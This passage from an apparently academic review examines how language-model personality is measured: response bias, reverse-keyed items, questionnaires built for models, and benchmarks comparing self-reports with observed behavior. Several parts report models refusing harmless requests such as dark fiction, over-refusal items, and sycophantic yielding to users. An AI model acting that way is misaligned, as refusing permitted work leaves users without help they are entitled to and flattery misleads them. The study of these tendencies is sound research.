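Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. An instrument is fully orthogonal when half of its items are reverse-keyed. The idea also applies to choice tasks. If the risky gamble is always option B, a preference for risk looks the same as a preference for the letter B. The risky gamble should therefore be option A half of the time.

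Orthogonality affects reliability because researchers flip the answers to reverse items before scoring them, so that 2 becomes 4 on a five-point scale. A forward item then reflects $\theta + b$ and a reverse item reflects $\theta - b$. The covariance of two items is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ if they are keyed in the same direction and $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ if they are keyed in opposite directions. Bias therefore makes the items on an all-forward scale look consistent, just as a trait would, but its effect nearly cancels out on a long balanced scale.

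If response bias makes up 85% of the systematic variance, roughly its share for language models, balancing the scale reduces the average correlation between items to about 15% of its former value. At the human share of 12%, the correlation falls only to 88%.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments on risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. These included questionnaires and gambling tasks, and ranged from entirely forward-keyed to fully balanced. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero and alpha became negative, reaching −.52 on one gambling task. (The model predicts slightly negative values when respondents differ only in bias. In a scale with two items in each direction, only two of the six pairs match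 and four are opposed.)

Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 for language models and −.41 for people. People's answers also become somewhat less consistent on balanced instruments, perhaps because reverse-keyed items are slightly worse measures.

The pattern held under ten ways of prompting the models, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. Reverse items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, and this could also explain the pattern, but removing the reverse items with negations from the Big Five analysis changed the forward–reverse correlations by at most .08. The evidence from gambling tasks is weaker than the evidence from questionnaires. In one task, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a model that treats losses differently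 from gains could appear to have a position bias.

### Making a profile by choosing items

If a proportion $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed, the expected score on a scale is

$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

The model from the worked example, with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5, would score 4.5 on forward items, 3.5 on reverse items and 4 on an equal mix. Someone could make the model look less neurotic, without changing it, by dropping the forward items.

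Meyer and colleagues made this comparison for 14 instruments, computing each model's profile once from the forward items and once from the reverse items. The two profiles often differed considerably, including for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The average absolute bias was .48 for open-weight models and .23 for proprietary ones, compared with .09 for the average person. The human figure understates how biased individuals are, because averaging over many people cancels out their biases.

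Published model profiles are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same instrument. Two research groups could test the same model with different but respectable neuroticism scales and get different results just because one scale has more reverse-scored items.

### What kind of bias it is

Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, though one might expect models trained to please users to agree with everything. A model's lean is fairly stable within one questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. Meyer and colleagues have no explanation for the lean.

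Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no general tendency to agree. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, phrased either as a choice between two options or as a yes/no question about the first option. In English, all five accepted the first option less often in the yes/no version. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts don't fully support this. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "no" as often when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,476 times. A tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains would explain both results. So would a preference for the option listed first in the neutral version.

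Social desirability is a separate bias that reverse items don't correct. A model that training has pushed toward approved answers will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel. This raises its forward mean and lowers its reverse mean, just as greater agreeableness would. Meyer and colleagues' method counts this effect as trait variance, so even the 10–19% of variance it attributes to traits may partly reflect how socially acceptable the answers are.

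Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. The models answered the same 60 statements once honestly and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, scores on all five traits shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all nine models.

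The team then arranged the statements in 30 pairs, matched so that both statements in a pair sounded equally good, and asked which one described the character better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs recovered the characters' true profiles less accurately than the ratings did, but most correlations were still acceptable (at least .50). Pairing also halved the number of answers, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

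The results show that a balanced questionnaire can be free of one distortion and still contain another. They don't show how much models distort their answers without being asked to, because the models in this experiment were instructed to look good.

### A test for new instruments

Items about model behavior are still subject to response bias. A model that tends to choose 4 can choose it for "I add disclaimers" as easily as for "I like parties". Each scale in a new instrument should therefore have about as many reverse items as forward items, and the instrument's authors should report how the raw answers to the two sets correlate across models. If the correlation is positive, the scale mostly measures bias, even if its alpha is high.

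The average gap between forward and reverse scores is a poor measure of how much response bias contributes to differences between models. Suppose half of the models have a bias of +0.5 and the other half −0.5. The average gap is zero, but bias still creates large differences between models. If every model has the same nonzero bias, there is a gap, but the bias doesn't affect how the models rank.

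Contreras wrote about half of the items in the model-behavior questionnaire as reverse-keyed, and reports average gaps of at most 0.22 points. However, two of the five scales, Boldness and Verbosity, kept few reverse-keyed items after selection, and Contreras advises reading them as forward-only. Response bias could therefore account for part of their alphas of .930 and .940. A general tendency to agree would raise a model's scores on both scales, but the two factors correlate at −.12, which is some evidence against a large effect. A strong shared bias could produce that correlation only if bold models were otherwise much less wordy.

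### Stable differences between models

Models can differ reliably even if their questionnaire scores don't measure traits. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, on subjects including personality, moral judgment and social dominance. Each model answered every item five times in English and five times in Chinese. Classifiers trained on four of the five rounds identified which model had produced each set of answers in the remaining round with 81–83% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was up to 78% when classifiers were trained on one language and tested on the other.

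These results show that the answers are repeatable, but a stable response bias alone could produce the same results. A model that nearly always picks 4 is easy to recognize in any language. Shao and colleagues did not separate trait from bias, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures which of the two identifies the models.

The data on unanswered items are harder to explain by a tendency to favor one end of the scale. Models could reply that an item did not apply to an AI, and the researchers repeated a question up to four times if they got no valid answer. The share of items still unanswered ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers alone identified the model 67–78% of the time. Models evidently differ in which descriptions of themselves they will rate, although the unanswered items also include refusals and badly formatted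 replies.

The word-rating study *Machine individuality*, by Kriegmair and Wulff, separates out response bias. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine each word is, and repeated each rating five times. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from differences between words that were shared across all models. Another 16.9% came from stable differences in how individual models rated particular words, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without these individual differences, the same analysis attributed less than 0.04% of the variance to them.

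Some of that 16.9% could still be response style, because the analysis removes a model's general lean toward high or low numbers but not a tendency to use the ends of the scale more than other models do. A further test makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13, which worked 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as predicting them from another model's ratings. If models differed only in how much they used the ends of the scale, their unusual ratings would fall on the same words, and another model's ratings should predict them about as well as the model's own.

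These individual views are not traits in the usual sense, because a model with an odd understanding of a rare word might give it unusual ratings for concreteness, humor and smell without having any general disposition. The method would also miss a disposition that affected every word equally. If one model really responded to everything as more exciting than other models do, the analysis would count that as bias, because a word has no reverse-keyed version. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences they found predict anything about how the models behave.

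## Questionnaires and rating scales built for language models

Contreras replaced items about parties and tidiness with items about 12 behaviors that research on AI safety and evaluation had already found to vary between models: agreeing with users, following instructions, confidence, refusal, verbosity, hedging, creativity, dwelling on worst cases, apologizing, taking initiative, warmth, and disclosing a point of view. For each behavior, Contreras wrote 20 direct items (240 in total), which are statements that models rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About half are worded so that agreement indicates less of the behavior. Each behavior also has five scenario items (60 in total), in which a model picks one of four replies.

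The items describe tendencies rather than feelings, and they avoid "always" and "never" because models tend to answer items with such absolutes uniformly. They also avoid asking a model to admit a fault. A model asked whether it refuses requests unnecessarily will disagree, so the item instead reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

Twenty-five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times in March 2026, each time in a fresh conversation. No model refused more than 0.1% of the items. This is weak evidence that the items suit models, because the prompt asked for only a number. Shao and colleagues let models reply that an item didn't apply to an AI, and got far more missing answers from some of them.

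### The five factors

Contreras looked for factors in the first 15 runs and kept only items that loaded at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on all the others. One hundred of the 240 direct items passed. The table gives an example item for each factor and the answer that raises a model's score.

| Factor | Items | Example | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | "I treat each interaction as a single question-and-answer exchange." | Disagree |
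| Deference | 26 | "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question." | Disagree |
| Guardedness | 16 | "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse." | Agree |
| Boldness | 10 | "I take creative risks in my responses even when a conventional answer is available." | Agree |
| Verbosity | 19 | "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." | Agree |

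Some of the names fit their items better than others. Verbosity mostly covers unrequested additions, such as background, disclaimers and offers of more help. Boldness combines originality with a willingness to express opinions. Guardedness is broader than refusal, since only six of its 16 items come from the refusal heading. Several of the others describe an impersonal manner, as in "I tend to communicate in a way that is functional rather than personable".

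The Deference scale has the most doubtful name. Its items mostly describe good behavior, such as acknowledging errors directly or re-examining the evidence when a user objects, and a model gets a high score by disagreeing with them. None of the 25 models did. Their scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.98, so their average answers were between "strongly agree" and "agree". The scale therefore separates models that rate their own behavior as highly as possible from models that rate it slightly lower. The three Claude models have three of the four highest scores, which could mean that they yield to users more, or only that they praise themselves less.

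### Evidence on the structure

When Contreras repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs, the matching factors had congruence coefficients of at least .957. This is above the usual threshold for equivalence, but it's a weak test because both halves of the data come from the same 25 models. A model's scores hardly change from one set of runs to the next (correlations of at least .965), so the loadings could hardly change either. The result shows that the answers are repeatable, but not that another 25 models would produce the same five factors.

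A more informative check repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. In each of the 17 repetitions, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed with their original factor, and in 13 of them every factor had a congruence of at least .90. The lowest congruences came from leaving out the developers with the most models. Congruence fell to .806 for Guardedness without Anthropic, .839 for Boldness without Google, and .611 for Verbosity without OpenAI.

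These figures are somewhat generous, because Contreras rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible before comparing them. Rotating them makes sense because the analysis can place its axes differently even when the space hasn't changed. The study also reports the smallest canonical correlation, which rotation can't affect. It is 1 if two analyses found the same five-dimensional space and lower if at least one dimension has changed. It fell to .46 without OpenAI's four models and to .59 without Kimi K2.5, the only model from Moonshot, so at least one dimension depends heavily on individual models.

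The number of factors is also uncertain. The study plan called for parallel analysis, an automatic rule, which suggested 19. Contreras rejected that number because many of the 19 factors had three or fewer strong items and no clear meaning. This was reasonable, since the averages of 25 models can differ in at most 24 independent ways, so 19 factors would hardly simplify the data. But ruling out 19 doesn't show that five is the right number. The five factors explain 31.2% of the variance in the 240 items, and Contreras chose five over six partly based on how easy the factors were to interpret.

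The confirmatory model fit poorly, with a fit index of .528. Contreras then tried exploratory structural equation modeling, a looser method that lets every item load on every factor, but the index rose only to .646. Keeping only the six best items per factor raised the confirmatory model's index to .813, though selecting the strongest items tends to make any set of factors appear to fit better.

The scenario items test whether a model's choices match its self-ratings. A model that rates itself as wordy, for example, should also choose the longer reply. Across the 12 original headings, however, models' scores on the direct items and on the scenarios were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. The headings may be part of the reason, because the factor analysis regrouped their items, so a score for "hedging" or "warmth" may mix several things. Five scenarios are also few. Even so,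 the result is a serious problem for reading the scores as traits, because two ways of asking about the same behavior should rank the models in roughly the same order.

### Scales that point in one direction

The reverse items should have protected the scales against response bias, but item selection left each scale with items scored in only one direction. This affects all five scales, not only Boldness and Verbosity, which Contreras advises reading as forward-only. In the published scoring key, disagreement raises the score on every Responsiveness and Deference item, and agreement raises it on every item of the other three scales.

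Part of this is harmless, because an item's direction was relative to its original heading and each factor draws on several headings. For example, "I do not introduce new topics or considerations unless the user asks about them" was a reverse item for initiative, while an item about doing things the user's way without comment was a forward item for compliance. Both describe a passive assistant, so it makes sense that they count in the same direction.

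Other items contradict each other. A model scores higher on Responsiveness if it disagrees with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also if it disagrees that it follows instructions exactly as stated. It scores higher on Boldness if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualifying language, and also if it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. The items in each pair have the same sign because models that chose higher numbers for one tended to choose higher numbers for the other, which is the pattern that response bias produces.

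A general tendency to choose high numbers would lower Responsiveness and Deference and raise the other three scores. The three largest correlations between the scales have the signs this tendency would produce: −.63 for Responsiveness with Boldness, −.64 for Deference with Guardedness, and .43 for Responsiveness with Deference. But the other seven correlations are no larger than .28 in absolute value, and a single bias should also have made Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity rise together. Response bias probably affects several of the scales without explaining all of the differences between them.

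### Comparing self-descriptions with behavior

To test whether the scores predict what models do, Contreras wrote 20 prompts that resemble ordinary messages. In one, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell, which a wordy model might answer at unnecessary length. In another, the user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for an anniversary dinner, which a deferential model might not question. Each model answered each prompt five times, for 2,500 responses in total.

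A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses. Three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the full set, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. People and judges used the same five statements, one per factor. The statement for Guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

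| | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

Human and AI ratings of the models' behavior agree moderately well, but the models' self-reports barely agree with either. The 95% confidence interval for the mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings is −.07 to .18.

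Noise in the human ratings explains only a little of this. If two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

The self-report scores are almost perfectly repeatable, so the reliability of the human ratings determines how high the correlations can go. This limit is .78 for Guardedness, about .56 for Verbosity, and about .65 on average over the five factors. Dividing the top of the confidence interval for the average correlation by .65 gives .28, so the average relationship is weak even on a favorable reading. The estimates for single factors are much less certain, because with 25 models each interval is wide. The interval for Boldness, for example, runs from −.33 to .47.

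Self-ratings and human ratings of Guardedness differ widely for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating was slightly below average, at 0.32 standard deviations below the mean, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above the mean, higher than every other model except Amazon's Nova 2 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6's self-rating was among the lowest (−1.98), but people rated it slightly above average (+0.27).

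Contreras considers Guardedness the most informative failure because observers agree about it most. But the questionnaire and the raters may not have measured the same thing. Many of the questionnaire items are about possible misuse and keeping a distance from the user. Raters judged whether the model held back, and a model can seem to do that on a harmless question just by giving a thin answer. The published scores suggest that this happened. Models that people rated as more guarded were also rated as less responsive (a correlation of about −.75), whereas the two scales are only weakly related in the models' self-reports. Models that described themselves as more guarded also wrote longer answers (a correlation of .46), which raters may have taken as a sign of full engagement.

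Self-reported Guardedness correlated with human ratings at .35 on the four prompts written to bring out caution, such as a request for a thriller scene about getting a fake driver's license. The correlation was not significant and was based on only about seven ratings per model, but the relationship might be stronger where caution is relevant. An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation across all the prompts, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected an error that had mixed items pointing in opposite directions.

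### The exception of Verbosity

Verbosity is the only factor for which self-reports correlate substantially with human ratings. The correlation is .40, which is 71% of the highest value possible given the noise in the ratings. Contreras suggests that models may describe their wordiness more accurately because their training places less value on it than on caution, so they have less reason to describe themselves in the approved way.

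The result depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported Verbosity is 3.72 standard deviations below the average, and people also rated its answers as unusually brief (−1.77). The correlation calculated from the rounded scores published for each model is .35, slightly below the reported figure, and it falls to about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. The main supporting analysis, which found a positive correlation within 13 of the 20 prompts, used the same self-report scores, so this model could have influenced it too. Confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models, by the study's estimate.

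Counting words and phrases gives the Verbosity scale little additional support. Self-reported Verbosity correlates only .12 with the average length of a model's answers. Its correlation with the use of phrases that offer more help, such as "would you like" or "let me know", is .35, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. If the scale measures a real habit, that habit is probably adding unrequested extras rather than writing at length.

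### Responsiveness and the AI judges

On Responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlate with the AI judges' ratings at .53 but with people's ratings at only .18. Many researchers use AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive. A researcher with only the judges' ratings would conclude that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

If all three measures reflected only one common trait, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would be at least the product of the other two correlations, about .53 × .59 = .31. The observed correlation is .18, which suggests that the models' self-descriptions and the judges share something that people don't. Training may have given the judges and the tested models a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

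The evidence for this is weak. The confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so one common trait remains possible. Comparing .53 with .18 gives a p-value of .042, which would not be significant after correction for testing five factors. The judges also had 100 responses per model to rate, whereas people saw between 7 and 19. But correcting for the noise in the human ratings raises .18 only to .26, so noise doesn't account for most of the difference.

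Contreras also tested whether the judges were simply responding to length, formatting and exclamation marks. Holding these constant raised the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings to .67. The judges did rely strongly on length when rating Verbosity. Their ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people.

### Dimensions from observers' ratings

If models don't describe their own behavior accurately, researchers can instead ask observers to describe it and look for factors in the descriptions. In *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach*, Müller and Sütterlin (2025) used the method that led to the Big Five. They conducted 400 interview-like conversations with various models and collected ratings of the models' behavior on adjectives that people commonly use to describe personality. Factor analysis of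 the ratings gave five factors, which they named Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness. They conclude that humans and language models have different personality traits.

The factors' names make them seem less different from the human Big Five. Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, and psychologists often use "antagonism" for the low end of agreeableness. Negative Introversion sounds like low extraversion with an unpleasant tone. Simple-Mindedness seems furthest from the human scheme, although the term can also describe people.

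In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) started with a theory of seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the Big Five, humor and honesty from a supplementary inventory of human traits, and artificiality and serviceability from earlier research on voice assistants and chatbots. They wrote 127 items for users to rate, then cut them to 90 after four experts reviewed them.

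In Dregger and colleagues' first experiment, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations and then rated it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in five versions. Three were told to use friendly, aggressive or self-mocking humor, one was told to be serious, and one had no personality instructions. Parallel analysis suggested seven factors, as the theory predicted, but the researchers kept only six because the seventh made no sense. Extraversion and honesty did not appear as factors. Items about manipulation and control formed an unexpected factor, which they named Machiavellianism.

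The second experiment produced no stable factors, which the team attributes to the small sample. Eighty-eight people watched a video of a chatbot helping a customer return a package. The chatbot gave good, medium or poor service, or its replies came from GPT-4o without special instructions. The alphas of the planned scales were still very high, at .97 for service orientation, .96 for agreeableness and .95 for conscientiousness. Viewers of the poor-service version probably rated the chatbot low on everything, which would make almost any set of favorable items look consistent.

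In the third experiment, about an IT security attack, participants also rated the chatbot on the BFI-2, the 60-item Big Five questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues gave to models. Dregger and colleagues report that it had poor reliability and uninterpretable factors, whereas they found the early results for their own questionnaire encouraging. This supports their view that items written for people don't suit chatbots. But the sample was again small for a factor analysis of 60 items. If the new questionnaire's problems in the second experiment can be put down to a small sample, the evidence against the BFI-2 is weaker for the same reason.

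The table groups the factors from the three studies by apparent meaning. It relies on their names and items because nobody has measured the same models with all three instruments.

| Apparent meaning | Contreras | Müller and Sütterlin | Dregger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the user | Responsiveness | | Service orientation |
| Kindness or hostility | | Antagonism | Agreeableness, Machiavellianism |
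| Diligence | | Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness |
| Liveliness | | Spirit, Negative Introversion | Humor |
| Mechanical or shallow manner | | Simple-Mindedness | Artificiality |
| Caution | Guardedness | | |
| Yielding to the user | Deference | | |
| Originality and opinion | Boldness | | |
| Unrequested additions | Verbosity | | |

The two lists from observers resemble each other more than either resembles the list from self-reports. Both observer lists include diligence and a dimension related to kindness or hostility. Simple-Mindedness and Artificiality match less closely. Dregger and colleagues had planned to include simple-mindedness as one part of artificiality, but only machine-likeness and monotony remained in the factor they found.

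None of the observers' lists includes a dimension like caution, possibly because of what the studies asked about and what they showed the raters. Everyday adjectives for people don't include an obvious word for refusing a harmless request, and a film recommender rarely has a reason to refuse a request. The omission is therefore not evidence that models are equally cautious.

Dregger and colleagues warn that dimensions derived from model data may be familiar human traits under new names. Contreras partly accepts this for Responsiveness, suggesting that it contains the same variation that earlier studies assigned to agreeableness and conscientiousness. Contreras's own comparison with the Big Five Inventory doesn't support this suggestion, because Responsiveness correlated most strongly with extraversion (−.47), and neither agreeableness nor conscientiousness was among its stronger correlates.

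### Whether raters describe the model

Trait adjectives can produce factors even if nobody observes a model. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyze how trait words relate in ordinary text, and found a general factor that runs from undesirable to desirable traits, much like the one in ratings of people. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* found structure in the probabilities of trait words, which also suggests that factors can come from the words alone. A rater who finds a chatbot polite may therefore also call it kind and reliable, just because these words usually go together.

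The design of a study determines how much this matters. Suppose $n$ people rate each model on two traits, $s$ and $t$. If each rating is the sum of the model's actual level $m$ and the rater's own contribution $r$, and raters are independent of one another, the covariance of the average ratings across models is

$$\text{Cov}(\bar{y}_s, \bar{y}_t) = \text{Cov}(m_s, m_t) + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Cov}(r_s, r_t)$$

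The first term describes the models and the second describes the raters. The second term becomes small when each model has many raters. If everyone rates the same chatbot and the analysis treats each rating separately, the first term is zero, and any factors come only from the raters or from differences in their conversations.

The film experiment is close to the second case, because the 172 participants rated only five versions of one model. The average ratings of five versions can differ in at most four independent ways, so differences between versions can't produce six factors. At least two must come from the users or their individual conversations. The humor factor is easiest to trace to the chatbot because the team varied its humor. The factors for conscientiousness and Machiavellianism could describe how trusting or suspicious the users were.

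Users noticed the chatbot's style of humor. On a five-point scale, they gave the aggressive version 4.00 for aggressive humor, and no other version scored above 2.29. They were less able to distinguish similar traits. The self-mocking version scored almost the same for friendly humor (3.47) as for self-mockery (3.49), and it was rated friendlier in its humor than the version instructed to be friendly (3.04). In the package experiment, viewers could tell poor service from the other levels but mostly could not tell medium from high.

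The ratings in the questionnaire study come closer to describing the models, because each model's score averages a median of 37 ratings. The agreement between people and AI judges supports this, since a shared belief that politeness goes with kindness would make the two traits correlate without making people and judges agree on which of 25 models is the most polite. However, a shared impression of overall quality could produce that agreement. If both groups find a model's answers poor, both may rate it as unresponsive and as holding back. Ratings of responsiveness and holding back correlate at about −.75, which suggests that people were making fewer than five separate judgments, although some of the correlation may come from noise that the two ratings share.

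Dregger and colleagues treat the users' contribution as more than error because they define artificial personality partly by the impression a system makes on its users, which they argue only people can judge. That definition is reasonable for designing a chatbot. But a trait axis has to order the models themselves, so it needs ratings of many models by many people, with factors computed from each model's average.

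## Refusal, deference and power-seeking in observed behavior

Researchers can study a model's tendencies by recording what it does in many situations instead of asking it about them. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 3,200 short situations, each with two options. In one, thirty spice jars are jumbled in a kitchen cabinet, and the model being tested can either sort them alphabetically or leave them and rummage for what it needs. Each option comes with an attractive reason, so neither is obviously right.

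The situations cover 20 behavioral patterns, all taken from human questionnaires: three facets of conscientiousness, five kinds of risk-taking, three of compliance, four of honesty and humility, and five of impulsivity. They also cover four kinds of interaction, in which the model chooses for itself, advises a user on daily life, advises a user on a task, or carries out the task. A model's profile is a set of 20 percentages, one for each pattern, showing how often the model chose the option that counts toward that pattern.

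Profiles are highly repeatable within one kind of interaction. When Liu and colleagues split the situations for each pattern in half, the two resulting profiles correlated at .933 on average. Profiles from different kinds of interaction correlated at .76 on average, with a range of .37 to .97. Profiles were most similar between the two kinds of advice (.89) and less similar between a model's choices for itself and its handling of tasks (.63).

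These correlations are each calculated across the 20 patterns within a single model. They would be high even if all nine models had the same profile, so they don't show that the models differ on any pattern.

Another problem is that option A was always the riskier or less controlled behavior, and option B the more careful one. The profile counts B answers for the seven patterns on conscientiousness and honesty, and A answers for the other 13. On average, seven of the models chose A 21% of the time. A model with no traits that answered B 79% of the time would score about 79 on the first seven patterns and 21 on the rest. With 20 situations per pattern in each half, its profiles from the two halves would correlate at about .90. A fixed preference for B can't explain everything, because profiles from different kinds of interaction would then correlate at about .95, but they correlated at .76.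 Still, the design can't separate a preference for the second option from general caution.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models the original questionnaire items. On a scale from 0 to 100, the questionnaire scores differed from the behavioral scores by 22.7 points on average. The formats could account for part of the gap, since a rating in the middle of a five-point scale counts as 50, but a choice between two options can only count as 0 or 100. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models reported this behavior more often than they chose it. Eleven of the 12 questionnaire items for that pattern are worded in the same direction, so response bias could have contributed.

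Liu and colleagues ask which dimensions organize a model's actual choices, but they report no factor analysis. The 20 patterns are headings from human questionnaires, and nobody has shown that models' choices group under them. The study's nine models would be too few for such an analysis, especially since three are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

### When self-reports predict behavior

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They then tested the models' behavior, using a card game to measure risk-taking and a word-association test to measure stereotyping. To measure honesty, they asked the models how confident they were in their answers to factual questions. To measure sycophancy, they had the models answer moral dilemmas and then showed them a user's opposing opinion.

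Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behavior were significant. Of these, 52% matched the direction found in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of associations matched the human direction.

This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because only temperature, system prompt and random seed varied within each model. A model could describe its average behavior accurately and still show no correlation between its self-reports and its behavior. The experiment with personas is more informative because the instructions created real variation. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

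Big Five traits may also be too broad for this purpose, since even in people they rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared them with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts a particular action from a person's attitudes and intentions toward it. For the card game, one such question is whether the model intends to flip cards carefully. Eleven models answered the questions and did the tasks, either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

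The table gives correlations within models, averaged over the 11 models. Consistency is the correlation between the values a model gave in the two setups. The last column estimates the highest possible correlation between two measures this noisy, using the consistencies as rough reliabilities.

| | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behavior | Rough maximum |
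|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 | .60 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 | 0 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 | .31 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 | .71 |

In the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking about as well as intentions predict behavior in people. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07. However, each set of questions described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read.

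This priming explains the result for sycophancy, because sycophantic behavior had no stable variation left to predict once the questions were in a separate conversation. For honesty, the association between intentions and behavior was close to its approximate maximum. The association for stereotyping was also close to its maximum, but in the wrong direction, with stronger intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers.

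The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation over all tasks when the conversations were separate. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable, but didn't make the behavior of any of the other nine match those reports.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests an even more specific self-report. It asks a model whether it will refuse a particular request, then sends that request in a fresh conversation. Accurate predictions would not be enough to establish a refusal trait, because the 300 requests range from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and a model could predict most of its answers just by recognizing which requests are harmful. The 100 borderline requests are a better test.

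All of these designs compare a model with itself, but a trait axis requires comparing different models. A model might predict its own answers well even if self-reports can't identify which of two models is more sycophantic.

### Refusal across kinds of request

If two tests measure the same trait, they should put models in roughly the same order. When scores on the two tests are normally distributed and correlate at $r$, the chance that two randomly chosen models come out in the same order on both is

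$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 50% for a correlation of 0, 67% for .5 and 86% for .9.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal in 24 models, half from US and half from Chinese developers, using four types of request, with 192 of each type. In the first, the user wants to gain power at nobody's expense. In the second, the user wants someone else to lose power but gains none. In the third, a power grab, the user wants to take power from someone. The fourth type, the controls, consists of requests that shift no power but that models often refuse anyway, such as requests for dark fiction. An AI judge counted a response as a refusal if it contained nothing significant that advanced the user's goal.

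The table gives the average refusal rates and the rank correlations between request types across the 24 models.

| | Refusal rate | Correlation with loss for another | Correlation with power grab | Correlation with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at nobody's expense | 3.1% | .82 | .69 | .66 |
| Loss for another | 14.5% | | .88 | .63 |
| Power grab | 23.6% | | | .61 |
| Control | 20.3% | | | |

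Models that refuse more requests of one type tend to refuse more of the others. By the formula above, about 71% of pairs of models have the same order by refusal rate for power grabs as for control requests, and about 84% have the same order for power grabs as for requests that only make someone else lose power. Average refusal rates over the four types range from 1.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35.2% for Grok 4.3.

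One factor describes the six correlations fairly well. Loadings of .83, .95, .86 and .71, in the order of the table's rows, reproduce all of them to within about .07. This is better evidence for a common refusal axis than self-reports provide, because the four measures are based on responses to different requests.

Some of the agreement could still come from the method. The same judge graded every response, and every model answered under the same system prompt with reasoning turned off. The judge also counted answers that failed to engage with the request as refusals, so a weak model could look cautious. In a preliminary test of eight models, turning reasoning on lowered refusal on average. The ranking could change if reasoning affected some models more than others.

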